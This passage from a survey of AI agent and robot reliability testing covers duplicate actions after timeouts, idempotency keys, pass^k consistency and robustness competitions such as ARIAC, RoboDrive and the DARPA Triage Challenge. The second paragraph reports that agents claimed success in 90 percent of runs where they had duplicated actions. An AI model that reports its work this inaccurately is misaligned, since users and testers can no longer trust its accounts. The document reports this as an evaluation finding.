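Looking first is sensible but can't solve the third case, as *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves. If the payment never happened, an agent that wants to finish the booking must retry at some point. If the first payment is instead delayed past that point, the agent has seen exactly the same things, so it retries and the traveller pays twice. Waiting helps only if the longest possible delay is known. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, even waiting an hour avoided both duplicates and omissions in only 84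 percent of runs. Offering keys for every action avoided both in 92 percent of runs, with almost no waiting.

Li tested nine recent models on simulated business tasks. When an action had gone through before a timeout, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5 percent of cases, because they checked first. When the action was still in progress, they repeated it in 56 percent of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in 25 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68 percent. Most of the duplicates were posts, emails and similar actions, because the simulated payment service already accepted idempotency keys, which let a service recognize a repeated request. When every tool accepted these keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. Agents reported success in 90 percent of the runs in which they had duplicated something, so testers have to check for duplicates themselves.

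Keys offer protection only if the agent reuses the right one. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt also contained an invalid key described as an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the invalid key was called a "candidate recovery key". Two related models, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key in all 40 cases with either wording. A safer design would have ordinary software attach the key instead of the agent.

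An agent can avoid making a second charge and still not know whether the first one went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software right after an action had taken effect. A version that logged actions and guarded against duplicates, but didn't check what had happened, produced no duplicates in 100 trials but left the outcome unclear in all of them. The version with all the safeguards resolved the outcomes, but ran at about one-seventh the speed of the version with none.

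### The same task twenty times

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, so testers repeat every task and measure the share that the agent completes on all $k$ tries, known as pass^k. If each try had the same independent chance $p$ of success, this share would be $p^k$.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of tries. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed about 0.03 percent of them ($0.665^{20}$) on all 20 tries. It passed 47.5 percent, so its failures were concentrated in the remaining tasks, which is useful for an operator who can keep those tasks for people. Qwen3.8-27B was much less predictable, succeeding at least once on 89.4 percent of tasks but every time on only 10.9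 percent.

A model that solves more tasks at least once may solve fewer of them consistently. In the software tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra got full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. A user who can check several attempts would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while one who has to trust a single attempt would prefer GPT-6 Astra.

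An agent can be consistent and still perform poorly. On one group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 33.3 percent on all three tries and 37.5 percent at least once. It was consistent mainly because it failed the same tasks every time.

### Has reliability risen as fast as capability?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found only small gains in reliability despite large gains in accuracy. They ran each model five times on each task. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability (how well a model's stated confidence matches its results).

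The score for consistency of outcomes is $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs on a task, averaged over all tasks. It is designed to separate consistency from ability, so a model that fails all five runs scores 1, as does one that passes all five. A model that improves from no successes to three out of five drops from 1 to 0.04, although most users would prefer the improved model. Two of the three robustness measures were near their maximum for most models.

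Results look more favourable when counting the tasks that succeed every time. The first pair of rows below comes from Li and colleagues' business tasks. The second pair comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which requires correct answers on all four tries at each of four versions of a question.

| Test | Model | Average success on one try | Success on every try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 15.5% |
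| Business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Question variants | Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Question variants | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

On the business tasks, both figures rose by more than 30 points. On the questions, consistent success rose by 24 points, with GPT-6.2 Astra reaching 92.4 percent. Single-try success rose by only about 8 points, partly because it was already close to 100 percent. These results cover only two pairs of models from one company, but they suggest that reliability has improved.

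Models still have trouble with rewording. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 91.5 percent of questions correctly on all four tries at a single version, so most of its drop to 73.7 percent came from the reworded versions. Rabanser and colleagues found that models handled broken tools better than paraphrased instructions.

Reliability has therefore risen along with capability on these two tests, but it started lower. Claude Opus 5 still failed at least once in 20 tries on more than half of the business tasks.

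## Competitions in simulation and on recorded data

Many competitions take place in simulation or on recorded data, where organisers can repeat a test as often as they like and a crash does no damage.

Some organisers script faults into a simulation. Others degrade recorded sensor data, or supply a machine and ask entrants to find situations where it fails.

### A factory with scheduled breakdowns

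The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition (ARIAC) since 2017. According to Open Robotics' *ARIAC 2018 Finals results announced*, NIST runs it because many industrial robots cannot quickly detect failures or recover from them. Entrants write control software for a simulated factory cell with a floor robot and a ceiling robot. The robots take parts from bins and a conveyor belt, put them on trays on driverless carts, and assemble them.

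NIST calls the things that go wrong "agility challenges". NIST's *Agility Challenges*, from the rules for 2024, announces eight and describes seven:

| Challenge | What happens | How the software can tell | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty part | A part on the tray is unusable | It requests a quality check | Replace the part |
| Flipped part | A part lies upside down | A sensor reports the part's position, or a quality check | Turn it over |
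| Dropped part | The gripper loses a part | The gripper reports that it holds nothing | Pick up another of the same kind |
| Robot malfunction | One or both robots freeze | A health message | Use the other robot, or wait |
| Sensor blackout | All sensors of one type stop sending data | A health message | Continue from a stored model of the cell |
| High-priority order | An urgent order arrives | A label on the order | Do it first |
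| Insufficient parts | The cell lacks parts for an order | It compares the stock with the orders | Submit an incomplete order |

ARIAC's *Agility Challenges* describes an eighth challenge in the 2023 edition. A simulated worker walked through the cell and either ignored the robots, stopped when the ceiling robot came near, or deliberately got in its way.

The dropped part, the malfunction and the blackout are faults in the robots or their sensors, while the rest are problems with the parts or changes to the work.

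NIST defines each trial in a configuration file. Each malfunction or blackout has a set duration and one of three triggers listed in NIST's *Orders*: a certain time has passed, the robots have placed a certain part on a certain cart, or the software has submitted a certain order. A malfunctioning robot stays where it is and ignores all commands until the malfunction ends. The choice of trigger affects how comparable the results are. A blackout that starts at a fixed time may come after a fast team has finished the step that needs the cameras, whereas one that starts when a particular part reaches the cart affects all teams at the same stage of the work.

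Entrants must not read the trial files, according to ARIAC's *Terminology*, but the format is public and they can write their own practice trials. They therefore know every kind of fault in advance and have to prepare for any combination and timing.

The health messages make the task much easier. They contain a true or false value for each robot and each type of sensor, so the software learns at once what has failed. Because the messages provide detection and most of diagnosis, ARIAC mainly tests the response. The faults are also of the simplest kind. A blackout would be an "off" fault in PX4's list, and ARIAC's blackouts include nothing like the frozen camera images that Suh and colleagues tested. The insufficient-parts challenge requires more diagnosis than the others because no message announces it.

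### One order through a blackout

NIST's *Configuration Files* includes a sample trial with a 500-second time limit. The first order asks for a green sensor, a red battery and a purple pump on one tray. The first green sensor the robot places on the tray is faulty. The red batteries arrive upside down on the conveyor belt. At 100 seconds, all the cameras stop working for 20 seconds.

Suppose that by then the robot has placed the tray and the green sensor, and is about to fetch the pump.

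1. The health message for cameras changes to false, and the images stop.
2. The pumps are in a bin and do not move. If the software has saved their positions, the robot can pick one up without seeing it. If the software takes a new picture before each pick, it has to wait until second 120.
3. When the pump reaches the cart, NIST's program announces a high-priority order for a blue regulator and an orange sensor. The software should interrupt the first order.
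4. The first blue regulator that the floor robot lifts slips out of its gripper half a second later. The cameras may still be dark, but the gripper reports that it is empty, and the robot can take another regulator from a known position in the bin.
5. The software submits the priority order, and the floor robot freezes for 20 seconds. Any work within the ceiling robot's reach can continue.
6. The battery still has to come off the belt, and the robot has to turn it over. A quality check then shows that the green sensor is faulty, and the robot replaces it. The cart drives to the warehouse, and the software submits the order.

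The blackout would have been harder if the robot had needed the battery during those 20 seconds, because a saved position on a moving belt soon becomes useless. The blackout doesn't affect laser profilers, which measure an object's shape, so a team that had installed one could still have located a battery. In this trial the belt carries only red batteries and orange sensors, so shape would be enough to tell them apart.

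### What ARIAC's points reward

NIST's *Scoring* gives the 2024 formulas. For a tray of parts, the correct tray earns 1 point and each correct part earns 3. A part of the wrong colour earns 2, and a faulty, flipped or wrong part earns nothing. If all the parts are perfect, the team gets one bonus point per part. The three-part sample order is therefore worth $1 + 9 + 3 = 13$ points, or $1 + 6 = 7$ if the team leaves the faulty sensor on the tray.

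The score for the whole trial is

$$TS = w_c\frac{TC_{\text{avg}}}{TC} \times \sum_i \left( m_i \times w_t\frac{T_{\text{avg},i}}{T_i} \times S_i \right)$$

$S_i$ is the number of points for order $i$, and $m_i$ is 3 for a priority order and 1 otherwise. $T_i$ is the team's time for the order, and $TC$ is the total cost of its sensors. The formula compares $T_i$ and $TC$ with their averages across all teams, and the two $w$ terms are fixed weights.

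If waiting out the blackout lengthens the sample order from 200 seconds to 220, the team's score for that order falls by 9 percent, whereas leaving the faulty sensor on the tray reduces it by 46 percent. The priority order has two parts but is worth up to 12 points, or 36 after tripling. A team could therefore do well in this trial without a plan for blackouts, as long as it checks its parts and switches orders promptly. The malfunctions and blackouts in the 2023 and 2024 examples last between 5 and 25 seconds, so waiting is usually workable.

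The cost term also discourages backup sensors. If adding a laser profiler raised a team's total sensor cost by 10 percent, the team's score would fall by 9 percent on every order, the same loss that the wait causes on a single order. Real factories face the same choice between paying for redundancy and accepting delays, but in ARIAC the scoring formula sets the trade-off, and a different formula could favour a different design.

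Times and costs are relative to the average, so an identical run would score differently against other opponents, and scores from different years are not comparable.

The final ranking combines the formula with the verdict of three judges. Four teams completed the 2024 finals, and Team Sirius won. NIST's *ARIAC Results* lists places and prizes, but not how much each fault reduced each team's performance. NIST's *Automated Evaluation Overview* describes scripts that run every team's software in an identical container and can repeat a trial any number of times. NIST could use them to run each trial with and without its faults and publish the difference, as in a fault-injection campaign. NIST's sample controller would be a suitable reference entrant because it performs most of the basic work and handles none of the challenges.

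The 2025 edition moved to a factory for electric-car batteries. According to *ARIAC 2025 Registration Open*, a notice to robotics developers, robots inspect battery cells with a lidar, test their voltage, assemble the good ones into kits, then build the kits into modules and weld them. Equipment malfunctions and changing priorities remained part of the scenario. NIST describes the focus as adaptability, autonomy and efficiency. The main change for resilience testing is that the entrants' own software had to find defects in the lidar data, whereas in 2024 a ready-made quality check identified bad parts. Detection is therefore part of the task, though for faults in the product rather than in the robot. The final deadline was 2 January 2026, with results due a month later.

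### An opponent on the power grid

ARIAC's organisers choose the faults before the trial starts, whereas in the 2020 Learning to Run a Power Network contest a program chose them during the run. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest's robustness track, in which software agents had to keep a simulated electricity network running for a week, divided into 2,016 five-minute steps.

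The main danger is a cascade. A power line that is overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, and its power then flows through other lines, which may overload in turn. An agent can reroute power by changing connections at substations, which is cheap, or change the output of power plants, which is expensive. The run ends as soon as any consumer loses power.

The opponent was a simple program that disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The agent had to wait a few hours before it could reconnect the line.

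Each week's score depended on the cost of running the network and used a scale with four fixed points:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −100 | Immediate blackout |
| 0 | As good as an agent that does nothing |
| 80 | Completes the week |
| 100 | Completes the week and cuts operating costs by a further 20 percent |

The final score was the average over 24 weeks. An immediate blackout in one week more than cancels out a completed week, whereas ARIAC's task scores never go below zero. The zero point is also a useful reference that ARIAC lacks, because an agent that scores below it has done more harm than good by acting.

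An agent from the Chinese company Baidu won with 59.26 points, ahead of entries with 46.89 and 44.62. The organisers' expert system, which used no machine learning, scored about 25. Completing every week would give at least 80 points, so even the winner must have failed to complete some. It could have completed about 18 weeks and done no better than a passive agent in the other six, though many other combinations give the same average.

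The agents received the complete state of the network at every step, including which lines were down, so, as in ARIAC, they did not have to detect the fault. They could also simulate an action before taking it, and all of the top ten teams did so.

The contest did test prevention. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) analysed agents from this track and found that some of those trained against an opponent acted preventively. Grid operators have long tried to run their networks so that the loss of any one line causes no further failures. An agent that does this well would not count as resilient under Rimawi's definition, which requires a drop in performance, but avoiding that drop is the best outcome for the people connected to the grid.

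*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) discusses the compromises in designing the opponent for the next edition. An opponent that is too aggressive turns the contest into an unrealistic game, while agents can learn to anticipate one that is too predictable. The organisers also wanted every entrant to face the same level of aggression. They limited the attacks to one line at a time, from a set of ten. Attack times and durations were the same for every entrant, but the lines attacked could differ. Some difference is unavoidable if the opponent targets heavily loaded lines, because agents that route power differently load different lines.

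The robustness track has only ten possible targets and no double attacks, so an agent can prepare for each case, and the track mainly tests known faults at unknown times. A second track tested less familiar conditions by changing the mix of power sources. Agents trained on five mixes with between 10 and 30 percent renewable energy and then had to handle unknown mixes within that range. The same Baidu agent won with 51.06 points. About half as many teams beat the baseline as in the robustness track, though this may be partly because the network was larger.

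### Degraded camera images

In ARIAC and the power-network contest, the data for the entrants' software are either correct or missing, but self-driving cars often have to work with poor-quality images. *The RoboDrive Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest addressing this problem that attracted 140 teams from 93 institutions and nearly 1,000 submissions.

The organisers altered driving data in 18 ways that affect cameras, including fog, snow, darkness, blur, electronic noise and heavy image compression. They also simulated three lidar failures: lost measurement points, dead laser beams and a restricted field of view. Teams competed in five tracks with perception models, which turn sensor data into a description of the surroundings.

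| Track | Measure | Baseline | Winner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects with cameras | Detection score | 22.8 | 52.1 | +129% |
| Mapping the road layout | Overlap with the true map | 15.7 | 48.8 | +211% |
| Predicting which space is occupied | Overlap with the true layout | 8.7 | 22.3 | +156% |
| Estimating distances | Relative error (lower is better) | 30.4 | 18.7 | −38% |
| Detecting objects with cameras and lidar | Detection score | 39.1 | 49.7 | +27% |

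Kong and colleagues give the first improvement as 56 percent, which is the gain divided by the winner's score instead of the baseline's. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a baseline of 31.2 for the same model, which would make the gain 67 percent. The improvement is large by any of these calculations.

It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to greater robustness. Many of the best teams used stronger image-recognition networks or combined several successive frames, which can also help in good conditions. The results tables don't include scores for undamaged images. If a model improved from 40 to 70 on undamaged images and from 23 to 52 on damaged ones, it would be better overall but still lose about as many points to the damage as before.

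The missing column also makes it hard to tell which conditions are most difficult. The winner of the first track scored 71.2 under one type of random noise but only 39.5 on images that were too bright. The brightness may explain the gap, or the scenes in that group may have been harder to begin with.

The choice of corruptions also affected the winning margin. DeepVision won the first track with an average of 52.1, against 50.2 for Ponyville. Without zoom blur, on which DeepVision scored 37.1 and Ponyville 18.8, the lead would have been 0.9 points instead of 1.9. Kong and colleagues attribute zoom blur to rapid changes in focal length, which are unlikely in a car whose cameras have fixed lenses. Ponyville scored higher than DeepVision on fog and motion blur, both of which a car is likely to encounter.

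The detection score itself combines two abilities:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1 - \min(1, e_k)\bigr)\right]$$

Here mAP (mean average precision) measures how reliably the model finds objects. The five terms $e_k$ are its average errors in an object's position, size, direction, speed and other attributes, such as whether a car is parked. In the track with cameras and lidar, the winner beat the baseline by 10.6 points, about 9 of which came from finding more objects. Its average position error was worse than the baseline's (0.54 compared with 0.44), possibly because the additional objects were harder to locate. For a planner that has to steer around the objects, an error in position could matter more than it counts in the total score.

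RoboDrive's rules banned teams from training on corruptions similar to those in the test. Without such a ban, a contest can measure how well entrants have prepared for its particular corruptions. Fei and colleagues' robot arms, for example, performed far better with a moved camera after training on altered scenes, and a model trained on simulated fog would probably have had a similar advantage in RoboDrive.

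Whether a corruption counts as similar is a matter of judgement. Teams could still alter their training images in other ways, and nearly all did. DeepVision randomly removed or rescaled certain frequencies in the images. Removing the high frequencies blurs an image, and the result is close to the blurs in the test. The rule barred teams from training directly on the test corruptions, but the results don't show how the models would handle a completely new kind of damage.

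With recorded data, an early mistake also cannot lead to a worse situation later, because the car in the recording follows the same path regardless of what the model detects. In Rubaiyat and colleagues' tests of openpilot, by contrast, corrupted lane positions were dangerous because the car acted on them. RoboDrive can therefore compare how much models misperceive, but it cannot show which errors would cause a crash.

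### Entrants who write the tests

In the UAV (unmanned aerial vehicle) Testing Competition, the organisers provide a drone and teams compete to make it fly dangerously. The competition began in 2024 at a workshop on software testing, and since 2025 it has also run at the International Conference on Software Testing, Verification and Validation (ICST).

The 2026 call for entries to ICST's *UAV Testing Competition* fixes the drone, its software and its mission. The system under test is PX4-Avoidance, an add-on for the PX4 autopilot that uses cameras to steer around obstacles. Each team submits a test generator, a program that decides the size and position of obstacles along the route. The obstacles are boxes that must not overlap and must fit inside an area of 70 by 40 metres (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, 2026).

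The call describes the goal as causing crashes or significant deviations from the flight path, but the working definition of a dangerous flight is broader and includes any flight in which the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. Near misses therefore count, and a generator can make progress by gradually reducing the distance. But a near miss is not always a mistake. If two boxes stand less than 3 metres apart, any drone that flies between them will come within 1.5 metres of at least one. Whether flying between them was a mistake depends on whether the drone had a safer way round and enough time to see it.

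The organisers score severity by the smallest distance between the drone and an obstacle, so a flight that passes at 0.3 metres scores higher than one that passes at 1.2 metres. They also compare the tests in each set and reward variety, because otherwise a team could submit many slight variations of one dangerous layout.

Entrants are limited mainly by time, because one simulated flight can take several minutes. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) presents an entry that first tries each layout in a simplified simulator, which is about ten times as fast and uses the same path planner. Other entrants have made small changes to earlier tests or used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of choices more deeply.

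Shrinah and colleagues trained a small neural network to use the geometry of two boxes to predict the smallest distance. They simulated 2,716 random layouts for a single straight flight and used 80 percent of them for training. To test a different mission, their program rotates and shifts that mission's most suitable straight segment to match the original flight. The network can then evaluate layouts for the new mission without new training data.

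The generator first produces many random layouts and keeps those with the smallest predicted distances. It then swaps in new layouts that make the set more varied, as long as the network predicts a distance below 1.5 metres. It runs only the final set in the full simulator, to check the predictions.

On average, 42 percent of the final tests were dangerous, compared with about 10 percent for the random generator that had produced the training data. The random generator needs about 10 simulations to find one dangerous flight, and the trained one needs 2.4. The trained generator must therefore find about 360 dangerous flights before it saves as many simulations as the 2,716 used to train it. That is a lot for one mission, so the method saves simulations overall only if the network is reused for many missions. Shrinah and colleagues found that predictions transferred less well when the flight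 paths differed in character. Two segments that look the same on a map can produce different flights if the drone arrives at a different speed or from a different direction.

They recalculated the scores of entrants from 2024 to 2026 and describe their own method as competitive with them. The comparison ranks test generators and doesn't measure how often PX4-Avoidance fails in ordinary flights. The 42 percent figure comes from a generator that deliberately looks for bad layouts, and the 10 percent figure comes from a random generator designed to cover many kinds of obstacles evenly, regardless of how often real drones encounter each kind.

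The variety score is also limited because it compares the layouts, not the reasons the drone came too close, so ten very different layouts may all expose the same weakness in the planner. In their tests of a search-and-rescue drone, Chambers and colleagues traced each failure to its cause, which is slower but more useful to developers fixing the software. Boxes can represent only some obstacles. A thin cable like those that MK30s hit in Texas and Michigan would be hard to build from them, and the rules do not include wind, moving objects or broken sensors.

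### Comparing the designs

| | ARIAC 2024 | Power-network robustness track | RoboDrive | UAV Testing Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What teams enter | Control software | Control software | Perception model | Test generator |
| Who chooses the perturbation | Organisers, before the run | A simple program, during the run | Organisers, before the test | Entrants |
| Do mistakes affect what happens next? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for the drone |
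| Does the entry learn what is wrong? | Usually | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| A high score means | Fast, cheap and accurate work despite disruptions | Few blackouts and low costs | Accurate perception from bad data | Many varied near misses |

ARIAC and the power-network contest measure how well software responds once it has information about a fault. RoboDrive measures robustness in the narrow sense, since its models must keep producing accurate descriptions and the contest does not score recovery. In the UAV contest, a high score reflects the tester's skill, and a very good drone would lower every entrant's score.

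None of the four mainly tests whether a controller can detect and handle a fault in its own sensors. ARIAC could test this with little extra work if NIST ran each trial twice, with and without the health messages. The difference in score would show how much a team depends on those messages. Replacing some blackouts with frozen images would make the test harder.

Dangerous layouts from one year's UAV contest could also become the course for a contest between drones the next year. The organisers would then rely less on their own imagination when choosing obstacles. They would need to first check that each layout has a safe route, and to keep some layouts secret so that teams cannot rehearse them.

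The contests also differ in how they treat a system that stops or does less than its full task. In ARIAC, a robot that runs out of parts should submit an incomplete order, and it still gets points for the parts it delivered. The power-network contest allows no safe stop, since the run ends as soon as any consumer loses power. This is stricter than real grid operation, where operators sometimes deliberately cut off a few customers to prevent a wider blackout. RoboDrive's measures give a model no way to report that an image is too poor to use, although a car could use that warning to slow down. In the UAV contest, a drone that hovers 2 metres from a box does not count as flying dangerously under the 1.5-metre rule, even if it never reaches its destination.

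## Field competitions in disaster sites and without satellite navigation

In a field competition, real robots work on a real site, where smoke, rubble and thick walls interfere with them in ways that organizers cannot fully control. The main recent example is the DARPA Triage Challenge, in which drones and ground robots search a mock disaster scene for casualties and triage them, or sort them by how urgently they need help. The contest held events in 2024 and 2025 and a final in November 2026 at Disaster City in College Station, Texas.

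DARPA's main aim was to develop sensors and software that can recognise signs of injury from a distance, and it lists robustness among the additional goals. The contest also tests how well whole teams of robots cope with bad conditions and breakdowns, because a robot has to reach a casualty before it can assess one.

### Six kinds of difficulty

The August version of DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), the last one before the final, lists six "challenge elements":

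| Element | What robots may meet on the course |
|---|---|
| Degraded sensing | Darkness, dust, fog, smoke, flashing lights, loud noise, simulated explosions |
| Obscuring obstacles | Casualties under shallow rubble, or with limbs overlapping |
| Terrain obstacles | Stairs, drops, narrow passages, collapsed buildings |
| Dynamic obstacles | Responders and walking wounded who move around |
| Dynamic casualties | Injuries that get worse without treatment, and people whom responders move |
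| Endurance limits | Batteries that may not last, with replacements only back at the start |

Teams can't remove most of these difficulties. Robots may not touch casualties, clear rubble or light a dark course with visible lamps. DARPA expects teams to combine several kinds of sensor so that, for example, a thermal camera can find a person whom an ordinary camera misses in the dark.

All six elements concern the scene or the length of the mission. DARPA does not schedule faults such as a frozen camera or a stopped motor, as the organisers of simulated contests can. Robots still break down, and DARPA tells teams to plan for "some level of failures and/or attrition". Teams may bring one spare for every robot they are allowed on the course. However, a broken robot counts towards the limit while it is on the course, so a spare can replace it only if the broken robot gets back to the start. Team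 members may not fetch it during the run.

DARPA also excludes extreme temperatures, uncontrolled fire and hazardous materials. High wind or significant rain can delay a run. A good result is therefore evidence of performance in reasonable weather after a disaster.

### Four gates and a lane with medics

The final had two parts. Four "gates" tested separate abilities, and the best teams then worked with human medics in the human-machine teaming lane.

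| Course | Task | Most robots at once | How speed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | Find and locate casualties | 5 | Earlier is better, over 15 minutes |
| Gate 2 | Make a first judgement of urgency | 2 | Earlier is better, over 5 minutes |
| Gate 3 | Report injuries, alertness and evacuation priority | 3 | No bonus for speed |
| Gate 4 | Measure heart and breathing rates | 2 | No bonus for speed |
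| Teaming lane | Help medics find and treat casualties | 10 | Earlier is better for location and first triage |

In Gates 2 to 4, DARPA tells teams in advance where the casualties are. A team without a suitable robot may have a person carry its sensors through the course, as long as the software makes every assessment itself. These gates can therefore test whether the software recognises an injury separately from whether a robot can climb stairs. Gate 1 requires both movement and perception, and it includes most of the environmental difficulties.

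The score for Gate 1 resembles the area under a performance curve. With $C$ casualties and a run divided into $T$ intervals of five seconds, it is

$$S_1 = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T}(L_i - 0.5K_i)}{C\,T}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the number of casualties found by interval $i$ and $K_i$ is the number of false alarms so far. DARPA rounds the result to a whole number.

Suppose the course has 20 casualties. Finding one adds 4 points at minute 3 but only 1 at minute 12. A false alarm at minute 3 loses the team 2 points and can't be withdrawn, so a robot that realises its mistake a moment later has technically recovered but doesn't regain the points.

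The teaming lane is more forgiving in that teams may update a casualty's evacuation priority at any time. DARPA scores only the last update, comparing it with the casualty's condition in the final five minutes of the run. This rewards software that keeps checking casualties, because a correct early judgement can become wrong when a patient gets worse or a medic stops the bleeding.

### The thresholds became easier

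Teams preparing in early 2026 faced stricter conditions than applied at the final. The January version of DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) set two thresholds, a score of 60 and 80 percent autonomous operation. By August, DARPA had lowered or redefined both.

| Rule | 30 January 2026 | 24 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate performance needed for the teaming lane | Top four teams, with at least 60 points in each of Gates 1 to 3 | Top four teams |
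| Autonomy needed for the teaming lane | 80% of each run through Gates 1 to 3 | 60% of each run through Gates 1 to 3 |
| Minimum for the Gate 1 prize | Score of 60, with 80% autonomous navigation | 60% of casualties found, with 60% autonomous navigation |
| Minimum for the Gate 2 prize | Score of 60 | 60% accuracy in first triage |
| Least time charged for a human intervention | 15 seconds | 1 second |

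Under the August scoring formula, finding 60 percent of casualties is much easier than reaching the old minimum score of 60. A team that finds all 20 casualties at a steady pace scores about 50 if it takes the full 15 minutes, and reaches 60 only if it finds the last one by minute 12. A team that finds 12 casualties at a steady pace over the full 15 minutes scores about 30 and still meets the new minimum. The June change log for DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) describes the new benchmarks as aligned "with accuracy rather than score". They no longer require speed, although a faster team still ranks higher.

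DARPA also loosened its limits on teleoperation, the remote control of a robot by a human. It marks a no-go zone around the team's controls and counts any time a team member spends inside it as teleoperation. In a 15-minute run, the January rules allowed 3 minutes of teleoperation and the August rules allowed 6. The January rules also counted each correction as at least 15 seconds, so an operator who needed five seconds to steer a robot off a kerb could do so 12 times. Under the August rules, the operator could do so 72 times.

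There is a good argument for the shorter minimum, because DARPA requires teams to take over a robot that moves erratically or leaves its area, and a large penalty for each brief correction gives them a reason to hesitate. The lower autonomy threshold is harder to defend as a measure of resilience. The difficult moments of a search may take up much less than 40 percent of the time, so a human could handle most of them while the robots still qualify as autonomous.

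The clock also doesn't measure what the robots are doing. Time that a robot spends stuck in rubble counts as autonomous as long as nobody touches the controls. Steering one robot out of ten reduces the autonomous time as much as steering several at once. Recording the number of interventions per robot and the reason for each would be more informative.

DARPA allows no human help with the medical judgements on any course. An operator may steer a drone through a doorway but may not mark a casualty in its pictures or confirm the software's diagnosis.

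### Working with medics

In the teaming lane, the drones start ten minutes before the medics. Once the medics enter, the casualties' conditions can change. Someone with severe bleeding needs treatment within about five minutes, and someone with a blocked airway within about ten. The medics carry phones that show each casualty's location and urgency, with warnings for severe bleeding and breathing trouble.

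DARPA combines five results and then adds a bonus for autonomy. The example shows how a fairly good run might score:

| Result | Weight | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent casualties treated in time | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Fast and accurate location | 25% | 60% | 15 |
| Fast and accurate first triage | 25% | 48% | 12 |
| Correct evacuation priorities | 15% | 60% | 9 |
| Correct choices for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% | 60% | 9 |
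| Bonus for at least 60% autonomous time | 15 points | Achieved | 15 |
| Total | | | 70 |

The separate results are useful because medics can compensate for the machines' failures. If the drones miss a bleeding casualty but a medic happens to find and treat them, the share of casualties treated still rises. The miss would show up in the location and triage results, which measure only the machines.

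The autonomy bonus is less well balanced. If eight casualties will die without treatment, each one the medics reach in time adds 2.5 points to the treatment result, so the bonus is worth as much as treating six of them. A crew close to the limit on human control might therefore leave a robot alone even when taking over would help the medics reach someone. This should not happen often, because people can control the robots for 10 minutes of a 25-minute run without losing the bonus.

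Large teams of robots need autonomy because DARPA requires a dedicated operator for every robot under manual control, and a crew in the teaming lane has at most six members for up to ten robots.

### Stopping safely among casualties

Role players lie on the course next to moving machines, so DARPA requires three layers of emergency stop:

- **Team stop.** The team sends a radio signal. A ground robot must stop moving at once and reach a safe state within 30 seconds. A drone must hover or return to its launch point.
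- **DARPA stop.** DARPA's staff send their own radio signal. It is compulsory for ground robots and optional for drones. The signal has to pause the robot without cutting its power, because a legged robot that loses power may fall on somebody.
- **Button on the robot.** Every machine heavier than 10 kilograms needs a large red button that makes it motionless within 5 seconds. Drones may weigh no more than 9 kilograms, so in practice this applies to ground robots.

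The DARPA stop provides a separate way to halt a ground robot if the team's own signal fails. A drone that has lost radio contact inside a building may have no working stop, so it needs an onboard fallback.

A drone that loses contact usually flies back to where it took off, which indoors can mean flying into a ceiling. DARPA therefore tells teams to make small drones land in place if they lose contact inside a building. The drone may not take off again during that run, and it still takes up one of the team's places on the course. The rest of the team can continue, so the group degrades gracefully.

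Emergency stops can't replace a robot's own ability to keep its distance from casualties. Ground robots may travel at up to 5 metres per second and must stay at least 2 metres away. At top speed, a robot would cover that distance in 0.4 seconds, before most people could react.

The penalties depend on the type of failure. If a robot hits a casualty, the whole team's run ends, but if it crosses the outer boundary, only that robot is out. If a robot comes too close to a casualty, officials stop it and then decide whether it can safely continue. These rules separate risk from usefulness better than a single score would, because a team can't make up for hitting one casualty by finding three others.

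### The November 2026 final

The final scene simulated an open-air market just after a tornado. Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that it contained 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements or slumped in cars, while others lay on the ground or walked around asking for help. RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots.

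The mix of drones and legged robots suited the scene because one type may be able to reach a casualty that the other can't. Drones can survey an open market quickly, but a heavy drone must stay 10 metres from a casualty, and only small or guarded drones may enter buildings. A legged robot is slower but may approach to within 2 metres and can climb over some of the debris.

According to the University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again*, RoboScout came third in 2024 and second in 2025, when the scenes were an air crash by day and an attack on a convoy at night. Battelle, a research organisation, won both times, but RoboScout outscored it by 247 points to 192 in the 2025 night scene, as DARPA's *Advancing the Future of Triage* records.

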